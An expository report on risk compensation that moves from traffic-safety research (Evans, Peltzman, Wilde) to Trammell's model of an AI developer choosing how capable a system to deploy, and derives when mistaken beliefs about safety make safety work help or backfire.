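# Risk compensation under mistaken beliefs about safety

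## What is risk compensation, and where does belief come into it?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to use something more dangerously once it has been made safer. The usual example is a driver whose car gets better brakes. Because the car stops in a shorter distance, the driver can follow more closely, brake later, or take the same road faster. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, a review of how road users react to safety measures, Leonard Evans (1991) traces the idea to a 1938 paper by Gibson and Crooks, who argued that a driver soon learns the new stopping distance and returns to the same relative margin as before.

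Discussions of better brakes tend to confuse three quantities. The first is the safety gain the brakes would bring if the driver kept driving exactly as before, the second is the change in how the driver drives, and the third is the net change in risk after both, which is what accident figures reflect.

Some made-up but physically sensible numbers help. Take braking distance as a crude stand-in for risk. At 80 km/h the old brakes need about 41 metres to stop the car, and new brakes that grip 25 per cent harder need about 33, a gain of 20 per cent. If the driver now cruises at 85, the car needs 37 metres, and about half of the gain is left. This is partial compensation. At a little over 89 the car needs 41 metres again, which is full compensation: the response exactly cancels the safety gain. At 95 it needs 46 metres, and the driver with good brakes runs more risk than the driver with bad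 ones did. That is backfire. (The stand-in flatters the faster driver, since a crash at 95 is also a worse crash.)

Evans has a simple measure for all this:

actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × engineering safety change

The engineering change is the percentage by which harm would fall if nobody changed their behaviour, and the feedback parameter *f* measures how people respond. If they do not respond, *f* is 0. Compensation is partial when *f* is between 0 and −1 and full when it is −1. Below −1, the measure backfires. The three speeds above give values of about −0.5, −1 and −1.6. *f* can also be positive, because a safety measure can make people more careful.

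Observed values of *f* vary widely. In a 1976 experiment by Evans and Herman, drivers waited in a stationary car and judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one. A more powerful engine gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, and they gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, which puts *f* at roughly −0.7. For drivers required by law to wear seat belts, Evans puts *f* between −0.1 and 0.2, which is practically no response. In most of the 24 comparisons he collected, he thought the data too poor for a single number and gave a range. He also objected, fairly, to the term "risk compensation", which remains in use, because it implies a reason for the response when researchers observe only the response itself.

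### Peltzman's claim and Wilde's theory

The best-known claim of full compensation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In the mid to late 1960s the US government made a set of safety features compulsory in cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, these included seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such devices. Peltzman concluded in 1975 that offsetting behaviour had cancelled virtually the whole benefit, with fewer deaths among car occupants but more among pedestrians, and more non-fatal accidents. Later studies cast doubt on this conclusion. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted it with several studies that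 had found large reductions in occupant deaths. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used detailed records of 236,000 vehicles in crashes and linked the standards to substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. It also linked them to somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, though bolder driving should have caused more. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some offsetting, but the engineering effects appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model on richer data and found little or none. Evans also objects that drivers could hardly see most of the new features, so a large response to them was never likely.

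Risk homeostasis is a stronger thesis than Peltzman's, and people often confuse it with risk compensation. Peltzman reported a full offset for one set of rules. The psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, held that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. People compare the risk they perceive with their target, adjust their caution when the two differ, and so bring the accident rate back to where it was. On this view, only a change in the target, not better brakes, can lower the accident rate per hour on the road for long.

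Evans thought risk homeostasis plainly false, and the data support him. If the theory were right, *f* would settle at −1 everywhere, but it does not. US road deaths per unit of distance were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Defenders of the theory prefer rates per hour or per head of population, which have fallen less, but Evans answers that no reasonable conversion from distance to time could remove a difference that large. Risk compensation can still happen even though risk homeostasis is false. A driver who gets better brakes may take part of the benefit as speed and part as safety, without aiming for a particular level of risk.

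### The survival function

A survival function shows how much safety is lost when use becomes faster or bolder. It gives the probability that no catastrophe happens for every combination of safety work and level of use. Safety work is effort that lowers the chance of catastrophe at any given level of use. The catastrophe may be a fatal crash or something far larger. In the table below, the figures are invented, and survival depends only on the ratio of use to safety work.

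| Safety work | Survival at use 1 | Survival at use 2 | Survival at use 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 20 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 40 | 98% | 95% | 90% |

In the top left corner, safety work is 10, use is 1 and survival is 90 per cent. Doubling the safety work raises survival to 95 per cent if use stays the same. If use also doubles, survival returns to 90 per cent, and compensation is full. If use rises to 4, survival falls to 82 per cent, and the extra safety work has backfired.

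### Behaviour follows belief, accidents follow the facts

So far we have assumed that the person choosing the level of use knows the table. Real people have only an opinion about it. The chances of survival that the decision-maker believes in and acts on are called the perceived survival function. People choose a speed, dose or distance based on this perceived function, but the actual function determines how likely that choice is to end in an accident.

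In a thought experiment in *Measures to improve traffic safety*, Evans (2004) compares two cars. One magically protects itself and its occupants in any crash, and the other carries dynamite that explodes on the slightest impact. People would drive the two cars differently, and they would do so just as much if the cars were identical and the drivers only believed they differed in this way.

In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) report a 2021 experiment in which experimenters asked pedestrians in Paris for directions, sometimes wearing a surgical mask and sometimes not. Across more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. The estimated effect was larger, 4 to 15 centimetres, when the mask led pedestrians to think the risk of infection was low. Only about a quarter of the pedestrians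 answered the question about risk, so the street result needs some support. A virtual-reality experiment with 64 participants provides it. Participants came 12 to 18 per cent closer to a masked figure on average, but the predicted shift was indistinguishable from zero for a participant whose estimate of the risk did not change. Even under assumptions chosen to be unfavourable to masks, the shorter distances never cancelled out the mask's protection.

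The link between perceived risk and distance is weaker support for risk homeostasis than Aranguren and colleagues take it to be. Someone with no target level of risk, who simply weighs the ease of standing close against the chance of infection, would also step forward on learning that the chance had fallen. The experiments do show that people adjust their distance because of what they believe about the risk.

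If people respond to the risk they perceive, a safety improvement that nobody notices should produce no response, and this seems to be the case. Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which invite faster driving, with shatterproof windscreens, which do not. But drivers hardly respond to seat belts, even though they know they are wearing them. Evans's explanation is that people react much more to the chance of having a crash than to how badly it would hurt them.

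If people adjust their care to the danger they perceive, a mistaken belief about safety can raise or lower the number of accidents. Herms counted accidents over five years at 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit 177 pedestrians at the painted crossings and 31 at the unpainted ones. The painted crossings had more foot traffic, but after adjusting for that, their accident rate was still about twice as high. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a false sense of security without slowing drivers, though the paint is less to blame if the city chose to paint the most dangerous crossings. By contrast, serious accidents fell when Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Wilde's side of the debate in Wilde, Robertson and Pless, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, attributes this to drivers taking more care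 until they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared, after which the benefit faded.

That fading matters to Wilde's theory. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a wrong estimate of risk disturbs the accident rate only for a time, because people see the accidents and correct their estimates; the risk they run stays different from the risk they accept only if they consistently misjudge it, like a thermostat with a faulty thermometer. People need a steady supply of accidents to learn from, so a mistaken belief can last when a catastrophe is very rare or can happen only once.

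### Errors of level and errors of slope

A person can be wrong about how safe things are (an error of level) or about how much safer the next unit of safety work would make them (an error of slope). These errors have quite different consequences.

The table shows why it matters which one it is. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that an operator always picks the level of use that it believes leaves a 90 per cent chance of survival. If safety work doubles from 10 to 20, an operator that judges both figures correctly raises its use from 1 to 2, and survival stays at 90 per cent.

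An operator that makes an error of level might always believe that it has twice as much safety work as it does. With 10 it thinks it has 20 and picks use 2, so true survival is 82 per cent. With 20 it thinks it has 40 and picks use 4, and true survival is again 82 per cent. Overconfidence lowers this operator's survival by eight percentage points at every stage, but doubling safety work still leaves survival unchanged, as it did for the well-informed operator.

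An error of slope changes the result. Suppose the operator is right about the first 10 units but mistakes the doubling for a quadrupling. It then moves from use 1 to use 4, and survival falls from 90 to 82 per cent. The safety work backfires entirely because of the mistaken belief. If the operator makes the opposite mistake, thinking that the new work has achieved nothing, it stays at use 1 and survival rises to 95 per cent.

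Proportional changes are what matter in this example, so an operator can be right about how many units the new work added and still respond as if it underrated that work. An operator might believe it has 20 units when it has 10, and 30 when the new work has brought the true figure to 20. It is right that the work added 10 units, but it mistakes a doubling for an increase of one half. It therefore raises its use from 2 to 3, and true survival rises from 82 to 86 per cent.

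Driving seems to offer examples of both errors. A US driver who covers 25,000 kilometres a year would drive for about 7,000 years, on average, before having a fatal crash, and Evans observes that drivers feel about equally safe in countries whose death rates differ more than a hundredfold. That looks like a large error of level, at least in the dangerous countries. Airbags may be an example of the error of slope. Evans estimates that they reduce a driver's risk of death by 10 per cent and thinks the public believes the reduction is much greater, so drivers who become even slightly less careful could lose more safety than the airbag adds. He offers this as a possibility and did not measure it.

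The economist Philip Trammell formalized the question in "Notes on risk compensation", which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2024. The post is not peer-reviewed, so it should be trusted only as far as readers can check its algebra. His running example is an AI developer deciding how capable a system to deploy, given the safety work that others have already done. He says he does not know whether risk compensation is large or small in that case. He notes that popular accounts often attribute the danger to people overestimating how effective safety work is. In his model, such mistakes can increase risk compensation, reduce it or leave it unchanged, and a developer with no mistaken beliefs may still respond strongly enough to make a catastrophe more likely.

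## What does safety work do when the decision-maker judges the risk correctly?

In Trammell's model, a rational developer who judges the risk correctly can offset all of a safety gain, or more, by taking more risk. This contradicts the impression, which he reports is widespread, that rational people offset at most part of the gain. We need this case as a baseline to see what a mistaken belief changes.

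### The developer's choice

People outside the developer move first and do an amount of safety work, S. The developer sees S and then chooses its capabilities, C, which covers both how powerful a system it deploys and how widely. The system either causes a catastrophe at once or proves safe. The developer does no safety work of its own, so C is the only thing it controls. The survival function is

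P(C,S) = exp(−C/S)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The earlier table of safety work and use follows this same curve, so again only the ratio matters. Survival is 61 per cent when C is half of S, 37 per cent when they are equal and 14 per cent when C is twice S.

The developer counts a catastrophe as 0 and a safe outcome as C + k. Here k is the value of abstaining: how much better the developer thinks it is to have no system at all than to suffer the catastrophe. It therefore picks the C that maximises

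expected utility = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

The benefit rises in a straight line with capabilities because Trammell measures C by its worth to the developer, so one unit of C is whatever improvement adds one unit of benefit. Every positive C carries some risk, but the model still allows for useful AI that threatens nobody. C = 0 stands for the most capable system that carries no risk, and k includes whatever that system is worth. Neither of these choices restricts the model, but the assumption that C can rise without limit does. A ceiling on capabilities would weaken the results considerably.

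Suppose the developer considers raising C a little. The extra capabilities are worth something only if there is no catastrophe, so each extra unit adds exp(−C/S) to expected utility. Each extra unit also lowers the chance of survival by (1/S) × exp(−C/S), and what the developer stands to lose is C + k. At the best C the gain and the loss are equal:

exp(−C/S) = (1/S) × exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Dividing both sides by exp(−C/S) leaves 1 = (C + k)/S, and so

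C = S − k

At any lower C the gain from going further exceeds the loss, and at any higher C it falls short, so this is a maximum. If S is no larger than k, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the developer stays at C = 0. Otherwise, putting C = S − k back into the survival function gives the actual chance of survival:

P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(k/S − 1)

When k = 1, a developer with 4 units of safety work chooses C = 3, and the probability of survival is exp(−3/4), or 47 per cent. If safety work doubles to 8, the developer chooses C = 7, and survival falls to exp(−7/8), or 42 per cent, even though the developer judges the risk correctly. Had the developer stayed at C = 3, survival would have risen to 69 per cent. Evans's feedback parameter *f*, where −1 means full compensation, is about −1.3 for this response.

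The developer does not stop at 3 because going on to 7 gives it a higher expected utility. With S = 8, stopping at 3 would give it 0.69 × 4, or about 2.7, while going on to 7 gives it 0.42 × 8, or about 3.3. By its own values it is right to go on, and it is better off than before the safety work, when its expected utility was 1.9. People who care only about avoiding the catastrophe are worse off. In the AI case, however, developers and safety researchers may value these outcomes in much the same way and disagree mainly about the size of the risk. If so, the safety researchers would also accept the extra risk, provided they agreed with the developer about its size.

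### What the value of abstaining does

The sign of k decides whether safety work helps. The table gives the actual chance of survival after the developer has made its choice.

| Safety work (S) | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 61% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% | 47% |
| 8 | 32% | 37% | 42% |

If k is 0, the developer thinks that having no system is as bad as the catastrophe. It sets C equal to S, so compensation is full and survival is always 1/e, about 37 per cent, however much safety work anyone does.

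If k is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, survival is certain as long as S is at most k, because the developer deploys nothing risky. Above k, the probability of survival falls towards 37 per cent as S rises.

If k is negative, the developer would rather suffer the catastrophe than go without the system. It takes large risks even when S is small, and safety work then raises the probability of survival, again towards 37 per cent. This is the only case in the basic model in which safety work improves safety.

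These differences follow from the formula C + k = S. When S doubles, C + k must double too. If k is 0, C exactly doubles, so the ratio of C to S stays the same. (Trammell's post says at one point that C must more than double here, but his own formula shows that this is a slip.) If k is 1 and S goes from 4 to 8, C must go from 3 to 7, which is more than double, so the ratio gets worse. If k is −1, the same change in S takes C from 5 to 9, which is less than double, so the ratio improves.

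A positive k means that the developer has something to lose. A larger k raises survival at every level of S above k, but it also gives the developer more caution to give up as S rises, so safety work can reduce survival by more. With k = 2, survival falls from 61 to 47 per cent when S goes from 4 to 8, a much bigger drop than with k = 1. Trammell suggests that k might be higher in the United States than in China, because life without AI is better in a richer country. If so, and all else is equal, the same safety work would induce more compensation from American developers, even though they would be more careful to begin with.

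The backfire is easiest to believe where S is so low that nobody uses the technology. Trammell's example is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototype, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer plane crashes than there are now. Safety work made flying worth the risk, and so made most of the crashes possible. The example is sound, but it concerns the total number of crashes. The risk per flight fell a great deal once flying became common, and the basic model can't represent that later stage because it lets C grow for ever.

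The 37 per cent comes from the shape of the curve that Trammell chose for simplicity. Other curves give other numbers, so the figure is not a forecast. The direction in which survival moves is the more general result.

### Safety work makes capabilities cheaper

Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. Suppose the government wants people to eat more carrots and pays for a better way of growing them. Carrots become cheaper, and the shopper buys more of them. Whether she also buys more potatoes depends on her tastes. If she likes a fixed ratio of the two in her stew, she uses some of the savings to buy more potatoes. If she cares only about calories, a small change in price can make her give up potatoes altogether.

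The developer is in the position of this shopper, with capabilities as the carrots and survival as the potatoes. Its survival is certain at C = 0, and each unit of capabilities lowers its chance of survival. If it insists on even odds of survival, 4 units of safety work allow it a C of 2.8, and 8 units allow it 5.5. Doubling S doubles the capabilities it can have at any given chance of survival. So safety work in this model acts like the farming improvement, because it lets the developer give up less survival for the same capabilities. A government that paid for safety work would therefore be subsidising capabilities.

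An example with invented numbers shows why the developer does not use the saving to increase survival. Suppose the shopper has 12 coins, carrots and potatoes cost one coin each, and she values a basket at the number of carrots multiplied by the number of potatoes. She does best by spending half her money on each, so she buys 6 carrots and 6 potatoes. When the price of carrots halves, she still splits her money equally, so she buys 12 carrots and still buys 6 potatoes. A developer with k = 0 values its position in the same way, as C multiplied by P, so it also ends up with more capabilities and the same survival.

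Suppose she also has 2 free carrots from her own garden, which correspond to a k of 2. At the old price they are worth 2 coins, so she has 14 coins' worth in all and spends 7 on potatoes. After the price falls they are worth only 1 coin, so she has 13 coins' worth and buys 6.5 potatoes. She buys fewer potatoes because the lower price has made her garden carrots worth less. For the developer, k is a large part of what is at stake when safety work is scarce and capabilities are expensive. As capabilities get cheaper, the developer can have so much of them that k hardly matters, and it behaves increasingly like a developer with no reason to abstain.

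Trammell notes that this way of thinking is similar in spirit to an appendix to Peltzman's 1975 paper on car safety. He mainly adds the question of which kinds of safety work reduce the extra risk that comes with greater capabilities and which do not.

### Other survival functions

The price interpretation depends on what this report calls the scaling property. A survival function has this property if, when safety work rises from S to S′, the developer can multiply capabilities by the same factor m at any starting level and leave the probability of survival unchanged. In symbols, P(C,S) = P(mC,S′) for every C, where m depends only on S and S′. For exp(−C/S), the factor is S′/S, so a developer that doubles its safety work can double its capabilities without changing the probability of survival.

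The property explains the earlier results without assuming a particular curve. Let x be the ratio C/S, and suppose that survival depends only on x. A developer with k = 0 maximises S × x × P. S only multiplies the whole expression, so the best x, and therefore survival, is the same for every S. A developer with a positive k maximises S × (x + k/S) × P. As S grows, k/S shrinks, so the developer has less reason to hold x down and survival falls.

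This argument works only if there is a best x, and one of Trammell's own examples has none. He offers S/(C + S) as a second curve with the scaling property and says that all his results hold for it too. The curve does have the property, again with m = S′/S, but survival falls so slowly along it that expected utility, S(C + k)/(C + S), keeps rising with C whenever S is greater than k. With S = 4 and k = 1, expected utility is 2.3 at C = 3 and 3.9 at C = 100, and it approaches 4 without reaching it. The developer would keep increasing capabilities without limit, and survival would fall towards zero.

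Squaring the survival curve, so that survival equals S²/(C + S)², is enough to restore the pattern from the basic model. The scaling factor is unchanged, and the developer's best choice is C = S − 2k.

The factor m need not be S′/S. Trammell also considers a survival function of 1 − C²/S, with survival at zero once C² exceeds S. Doubling capabilities at the same survival probability then requires four times the safety work, so m is the square root of S′/S. With k = 0, the developer chooses C = √(S/3), and survival is always two thirds. The curve is nearly flat at first, so small amounts of C carry almost no risk, but the result still holds, with a milder backfire.

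| Survival function | k = 0, any S | k = 1, S = 4 | k = 1, S = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−C/S) | 37% | 47% | 42% |
| S²/(C + S)² | 25% | 44% | 33% |
| 1 − C²/S | 67% | 81% | 78% |

Suppose instead that the scaling property fails because each unit of safety work makes one more unit of capabilities completely harmless, and only capabilities beyond that point add risk. The probability of survival is then 1 when C ≤ S and exp(−(C − S)) when C > S. With k = 0 and no safety work, the developer chooses C = 1 and survival is 37 per cent, as before. It still chooses C = 1 with half a unit of safety work, which raises survival to 61 per cent, and with one unit, which makes survival certain. With more than one unit, it raises C only to S, so survival stays certain and safety work doesn't backfire at any level.

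The difference lies in which systems the safety work helps most. In this last example, once C is past the harmless zone, extra safety work adds less to survival the higher C is. The developer therefore gains little by moving to a more capable system, and each unit of capability given up now adds more to survival. Under exp(−C/S), by contrast, raising S from 4 to 8 adds 10 percentage points to survival at C = 1 and 21 points at C = 3, which gives the developer a reason to choose a more capable system.

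Trammell argues that safety work must resemble a price cut on capabilities "on average", because survival is already certain at C = 0, so the gain in survival from safety work has to start at zero and grow. This is true but weaker than it sounds, because the gain may grow only at very low levels of capabilities and shrink from there on, and the developer's response depends on how the gain changes around the level it would choose. Trammell therefore advises people who want to avoid compensation to make the medium-capability system that was coming anyway much safer, without doing the same for the high-capability system that the developer was holding back out of fear. He adds that there may be other good reasons to work on the most capable systems.

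### Why driving models usually find only partial compensation

Economists and traffic researchers developed similar models of drivers long before anyone applied them to AI. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites Blomquist (1986) for the basic assumption that a driver weighs wanted and unwanted consequences and aims for the best total. In the line of work that began with O'Neill (1977), the driver chooses only a speed. Going faster saves time but raises the expected harm from crashes, and the best speed is the one beyond which the time saved no longer justifies the added harm. A safety improvement raises that speed. According to Evans, the rational driver in these models takes part of the improvement as shorter trips and part as safety, so risk falls, but by less than the engineers expected.

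These drivers and Trammell's developer are all rational, so rationality cannot explain why their responses differ. A simple version of the speed problem suggests what the explanation is. Let the cost of travel time be A/v, where v is speed, and let the expected harm be Bv²/S. The driver minimizes the total by choosing v so that v³ = AS/(2B). When S doubles, the best speed rises by 26 per cent, say from 80 to 101 km/h. Expected harm then falls by 21 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent it would have fallen at the old speed. That makes *f* about −0.6.

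Compensation is only partial here because each further increase in speed saves less time. Going from 40 to 80 km/h saves 45 minutes on a 60-kilometre trip, and going from 80 to 120 saves another 15. If every extra kilometre per hour were worth as much as the last, the driver in the same calculation would double the speed when S doubled, and expected harm would double as well. A driver can never save more than the trip's duration, whereas the developer in the basic model can always gain more by going further.

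The driving model in *overtaking and utility maximization modelling exercise* allows for perfect as well as partial compensation. The driver balances expected travel costs and accident losses against the profit from arriving. This profit resembles Trammell's benefit given survival, since the driver has to arrive to collect it.

Evans doubted that any of this describes real drivers. People who amble to their cars after work do not seem to be trading seconds against the risk of death when they drive. He mentioned a survey in Kuwait in which 30 per cent of car occupants had no particular destination and were driving around to keep cool in the air conditioning. He also could not imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. He allowed that estimates of risk probably matter a great deal to a racing driver, who gains enormously from going slightly faster. A developer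 deciding on a major release seems closer to the racing driver than to the commuter, because the decision is deliberate and the gains are large. That makes the assumption of a calculating developer more reasonable, though it is not evidence that any developer has the preferences in the model.

### The order of moves

All the results so far require the developer to choose C after the safety work is done. If it has already chosen C and cannot change its choice, there is no compensation. For example, with k = 1 and S = 4, the developer chooses C = 3. If outsiders then raise S to 8, the chance of survival rises from 47 to 69 per cent and stays there.

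In practice, the developer can usually decide again after the safety work arrives. The chance of survival then rises from 47 to 69 per cent at first, and drops to 42 per cent once the developer adjusts. The delay can do a lot of good. Where the danger is continuous, as on the roads, there are fewer accidents until people adjust. If the danger from a deployed system passes before the developer can move to a more capable one, the gain for that system is permanent. Trammell therefore recommends safety work in areas where compensation is slow.

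A long lag also makes compensation hard to detect. Drivers may need years to notice that cars have become safer, through advertising or through seeing fewer friends injured, and speed limits may take longer still to change. Accident figures from the first years after a safety measure can thus make its lasting benefit look larger than it is. Similarly, a researcher who sees no faster deployment in the month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little. Trammell suggests that compensation may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more reliable. The added reliability may have made some AI companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have, though he does not measure this effect.

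A developer may also offset outsiders' safety work by doing less of its own. If outsiders add 4 units and the developer cuts 4, S does not change. Economists call this crowding out, and Trammell leaves it out of the basic model so that he can study the change in C alone. He also leaves out competition between developers, which Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and others have modelled separately.

A developer that moves first can still compensate, because it can respond to safety work that it expects. Suppose S is 4 today, and the developer is sure that outsiders will raise it to 8 before its system is in use. It will choose C = 7 now. If outsiders do the work as expected, survival is 42 per cent, the same as if the developer had waited. If they never do it, S stays at 4 and survival is exp(−7/4), or 17 per cent.

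## When does a mistaken belief reverse the effect of safety work?

Economists who study product safety have long suspected that a safety measure can raise risk if people misjudge it. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz report in *Beneficial safety decreases* (2010) that the economist Kip Viscusi found in 1984 that the conditions for a backfire were hard to meet in his model, but he thought a backfire was conceivable if people misperceive the probability of an accident. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985) discusses safety caps meant to keep children out of medicine bottles. Poisonings from the capped products did not fall, and the article lists misperception of how much the rule reduced risk as one reason the benefits of such a rule may be "more than offset". It acknowledges that the data cannot separate the effect of the caps from that of other changes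 in behaviour during the 1970s.

In the basic model, safety work can backfire even when beliefs about safety are correct. A mistaken belief can make that backfire worse, but it can also make harmful safety work helpful or helpful safety work harmful. The outcome depends on how the belief changes as safety work increases, and the model gives an exact test for it.

### The test

Let s(S) be perceived safety, the amount of safety work the developer acts as if it had when the true amount is S. The developer believes that survival is exp(−C/s(S)). It solves the same problem as before with s(S) in place of S, so it chooses

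C = s(S) − k

as long as s(S) is greater than k, and C = 0 otherwise. The true curve has not changed, so the actual chance of survival is

exp(−C/S) = exp(−(s(S) − k)/S)

Survival rises when C/S falls, which happens when capabilities grow by a smaller proportion than safety work does. Write s′(S) for the amount by which perceived safety rises when S rises by one small unit. Capabilities rise by the same amount, because k is fixed. The condition is therefore

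s′(S)/(s(S) − k) < 1/S

Multiplying both sides by S and by s(S) − k, which are both positive, and rearranging gives the test. More safety work raises actual survival exactly when

s(S) − S·s′(S) > k

This inequality does not appear in Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*. It follows from his model by the steps above.

The left-hand side is the part of perceived safety that remains after crediting real work at the current rate. Suppose the developer has 4 units of safety work, believes it has 7, and counts each new unit as one unit. At that rate, its real work accounts for 4 of the 7 units, so the left-hand side is 3. Safety work helps if the left-hand side is larger than k.

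A developer with correct beliefs has no remainder, so safety work helps only if k is negative, as in the basic model. If a developer is right about its present level of safety but misjudges the next unit, safety work helps only if s′(S) < 1 − k/S. With k = 1 and S = 4, this means the developer must believe that each new unit of safety work adds less than three quarters of the safety it really adds. A slight underestimate weakens the backfire but doesn't remove it. If the developer judges the next unit correctly but overestimates its present level of safety, safety work helps when the overestimate is larger than k.

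The test applies to small increases in S. For a large jump, the ratio C/S before and after settles the matter directly.

### Six beliefs about the same safety work

In the table, k is 1 and safety work doubles from 4 to 8. Safety work helps only if the remainder, given in the last column, exceeds 1.

| Developer's belief | Perceived safety | Capabilities chosen | Actual survival | s(S) − S·s′(S) |
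|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 → 8 | 3 → 7 | 47% → 42% | 0 |
| Safety always overrated twofold | 8 → 16 | 7 → 15 | 17% → 15% | 0 |
| Overrated by a constant 3 | 7 → 11 | 6 → 10 | 22% → 29% | 3 |
| Perceived safety S^1.5 | 8 → 22.6 | 7 → 21.6 | 17% → 7% | −4 → −11.3 |
| Perceived safety S^0.5 | 2 → 2.8 | 1 → 1.8 | 78% → 80% | 1 → 1.4 |
| Improvement unnoticed | 4 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 47% → 69% | 4 |

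The first row is the benchmark. The developer more than doubles its capabilities when safety work doubles, and survival falls.

The developer in the second row might think that every safety method works twice as well as it does. This mistake lowers survival to 17 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for a well-informed developer. But perceived safety still doubles when actual safety doubles, so the developer responds as a well-informed one would, only from a more dangerous starting point. Survival falls by about 12 per cent of its initial value in both rows.

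A developer might overestimate safety by a constant 3 units because it believes the technology is inherently safer than it is, while judging correctly how much safety work adds. At first, it relies on 7 units of safety, of which 4 are real. After the new work, it relies on 11, of which 8 are real. The overestimate is then a smaller share of the total, so the developer's capabilities are better matched to its actual safety.

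With s(S) = S + 3 and k = 1, the developer chooses C = S + 2, as would a well-informed developer with k = −2. An overconfident developer that values abstaining therefore behaves like an accurate one that would rather suffer the catastrophe than go without the system. Safety work helps both, because they take large risks when S is small and those risks grow proportionally more slowly than S. As S grows, their survival rises towards 37 per cent. Survival for an accurate developer with k = 1 falls towards the same figure, so the overconfident developer never becomes safer than an accurate developer with the same k.

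The size of k still matters. If k were 5 instead of 1, a constant overestimate of 3 would not be enough. The developer would go from C = 2 to C = 6, and survival would fall from 61 to 47 per cent.

Underrating safety by a constant amount has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer always thinks it has 2 fewer units of safety than it does. With k = 1, it acts like an accurate developer with k = 3, choosing C = 1 when S is 4 and C = 5 when S is 8. Its survival falls from 78 to 54 per cent, a much larger drop than for an accurate developer with k = 1, because a fixed amount of extra caution protects less as safety work accumulates. The cautious developer is still safer than the accurate one at both points.

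In the fourth row, the overestimate grows with S. The developer might think that safety methods strengthen one another when they only add up. (Under the formula S^1.5, the belief is correct at S = 1, too low below that and too high above it.) Doubling real safety work multiplies perceived safety by about 2.8, so the developer raises capabilities to just over three times their old level. The developer already had too little real safety for its capabilities, and each further unit of safety work widens the gap.

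At S = 4, the developers in the second and fourth rows both think they have 8 units of safety, both choose C = 7, and both have a 17 per cent chance of survival. The same would be true of a third developer that always overrates its safety by 4 units. When S rises to 8, survival falls to 15 per cent for the developer in the second row and 7 per cent for the one in the fourth, but rises to 25 per cent for the third developer. All three are equally overconfident at S = 4, so researchers who surveyed only their overconfidence at that level could not predict whether more safety work would help them. The researchers would also need to find out how the developers' beliefs change when safety work is added.

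The S^0.5 developer thinks that new safety work mostly duplicates what it already has. At S = 8 it credits itself with only 2.8 units. Despite this large underestimate, the table shows a gain of only two percentage points, because the row starts at the turning point, S = 4, where the remainder for this belief (half the square root of S) equals 1. Below the turning point, more safety work reduces survival, from 100 per cent at S = 1 to 78 per cent at S = 4. Above it, survival rises again, reaching 91 per cent at S = 100.

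If the developer does not notice the improvement at all, its capabilities stay at 3 and the new safety work has its full effect. The result is the same 69 per cent that the developer would get by committing to C = 3 in advance. Trammell mentions secret safety work as the extreme case of work that people underrate, but doubts that it is often possible, because a developer usually has to know about a safety technique to use it.

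It is more realistic to assume that a developer notices some of the new safety work. Viscusi (1995), in *Government Action, Biases in Risk Perception, and Insurance Decisions*, models perceived risk as an average of a person's prior belief and the actual risk, weighted by how much information the person thinks each contains. Perceived risk therefore moves in the same direction as actual risk, but not as far. Viscusi averages probabilities, but the same idea can be applied to amounts of safety work. If a developer correctly believes that S is 4, S then rises to 8, and the developer gives equal weight to the old belief and the new truth, it thinks S is 6. It chooses C = 5, and survival rises from 47 to 54 per cent. With k = 1, the new safety work helps only if the old belief has a weight of more than a quarter.

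Trammell came close to the test in a reply to a reader who thought that developers and safety researchers disagree mostly about the facts. He answered that a proportional disagreement about the risk changes little, and that what matters is disagreement about the effectiveness of additional safety work. He then refined this to disagreement about how far safety work reduces the risk that comes from additional capabilities. The constant overestimate shows why the refinement is needed. That developer is right that the new work added 4 units, but it underestimates the resulting fall in the risk from additional capabilities, which is what governs its choice. It thinks the risk from one more unit of capabilities, 1/s(S) in proportional terms, has fallen from 1/7 to 1/11, a cut of 36 per cent, when it has actually fallen from 1/4 to 1/8, a cut of 50 per cent.

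### Helpful safety work turned harmful

When k is positive, a belief that grows too fast worsens a backfire that would have happened anyway. When k is negative, such a belief can do more harm by making safety work backfire when it would otherwise have been useful.

Suppose k = −1. If beliefs are correct, survival rises steadily with safety work. If perceived safety is instead S^1.5, the remainder is −0.5 × S^1.5, which stays above −1 only while S^1.5 is less than 2, or S is below about 1.6. Beyond that point, more safety work lowers survival.

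| Safety work (S) | Survival with correct belief | Survival with perceived safety S^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 7% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 22% | 15% |
| 4 | 29% | 11% |
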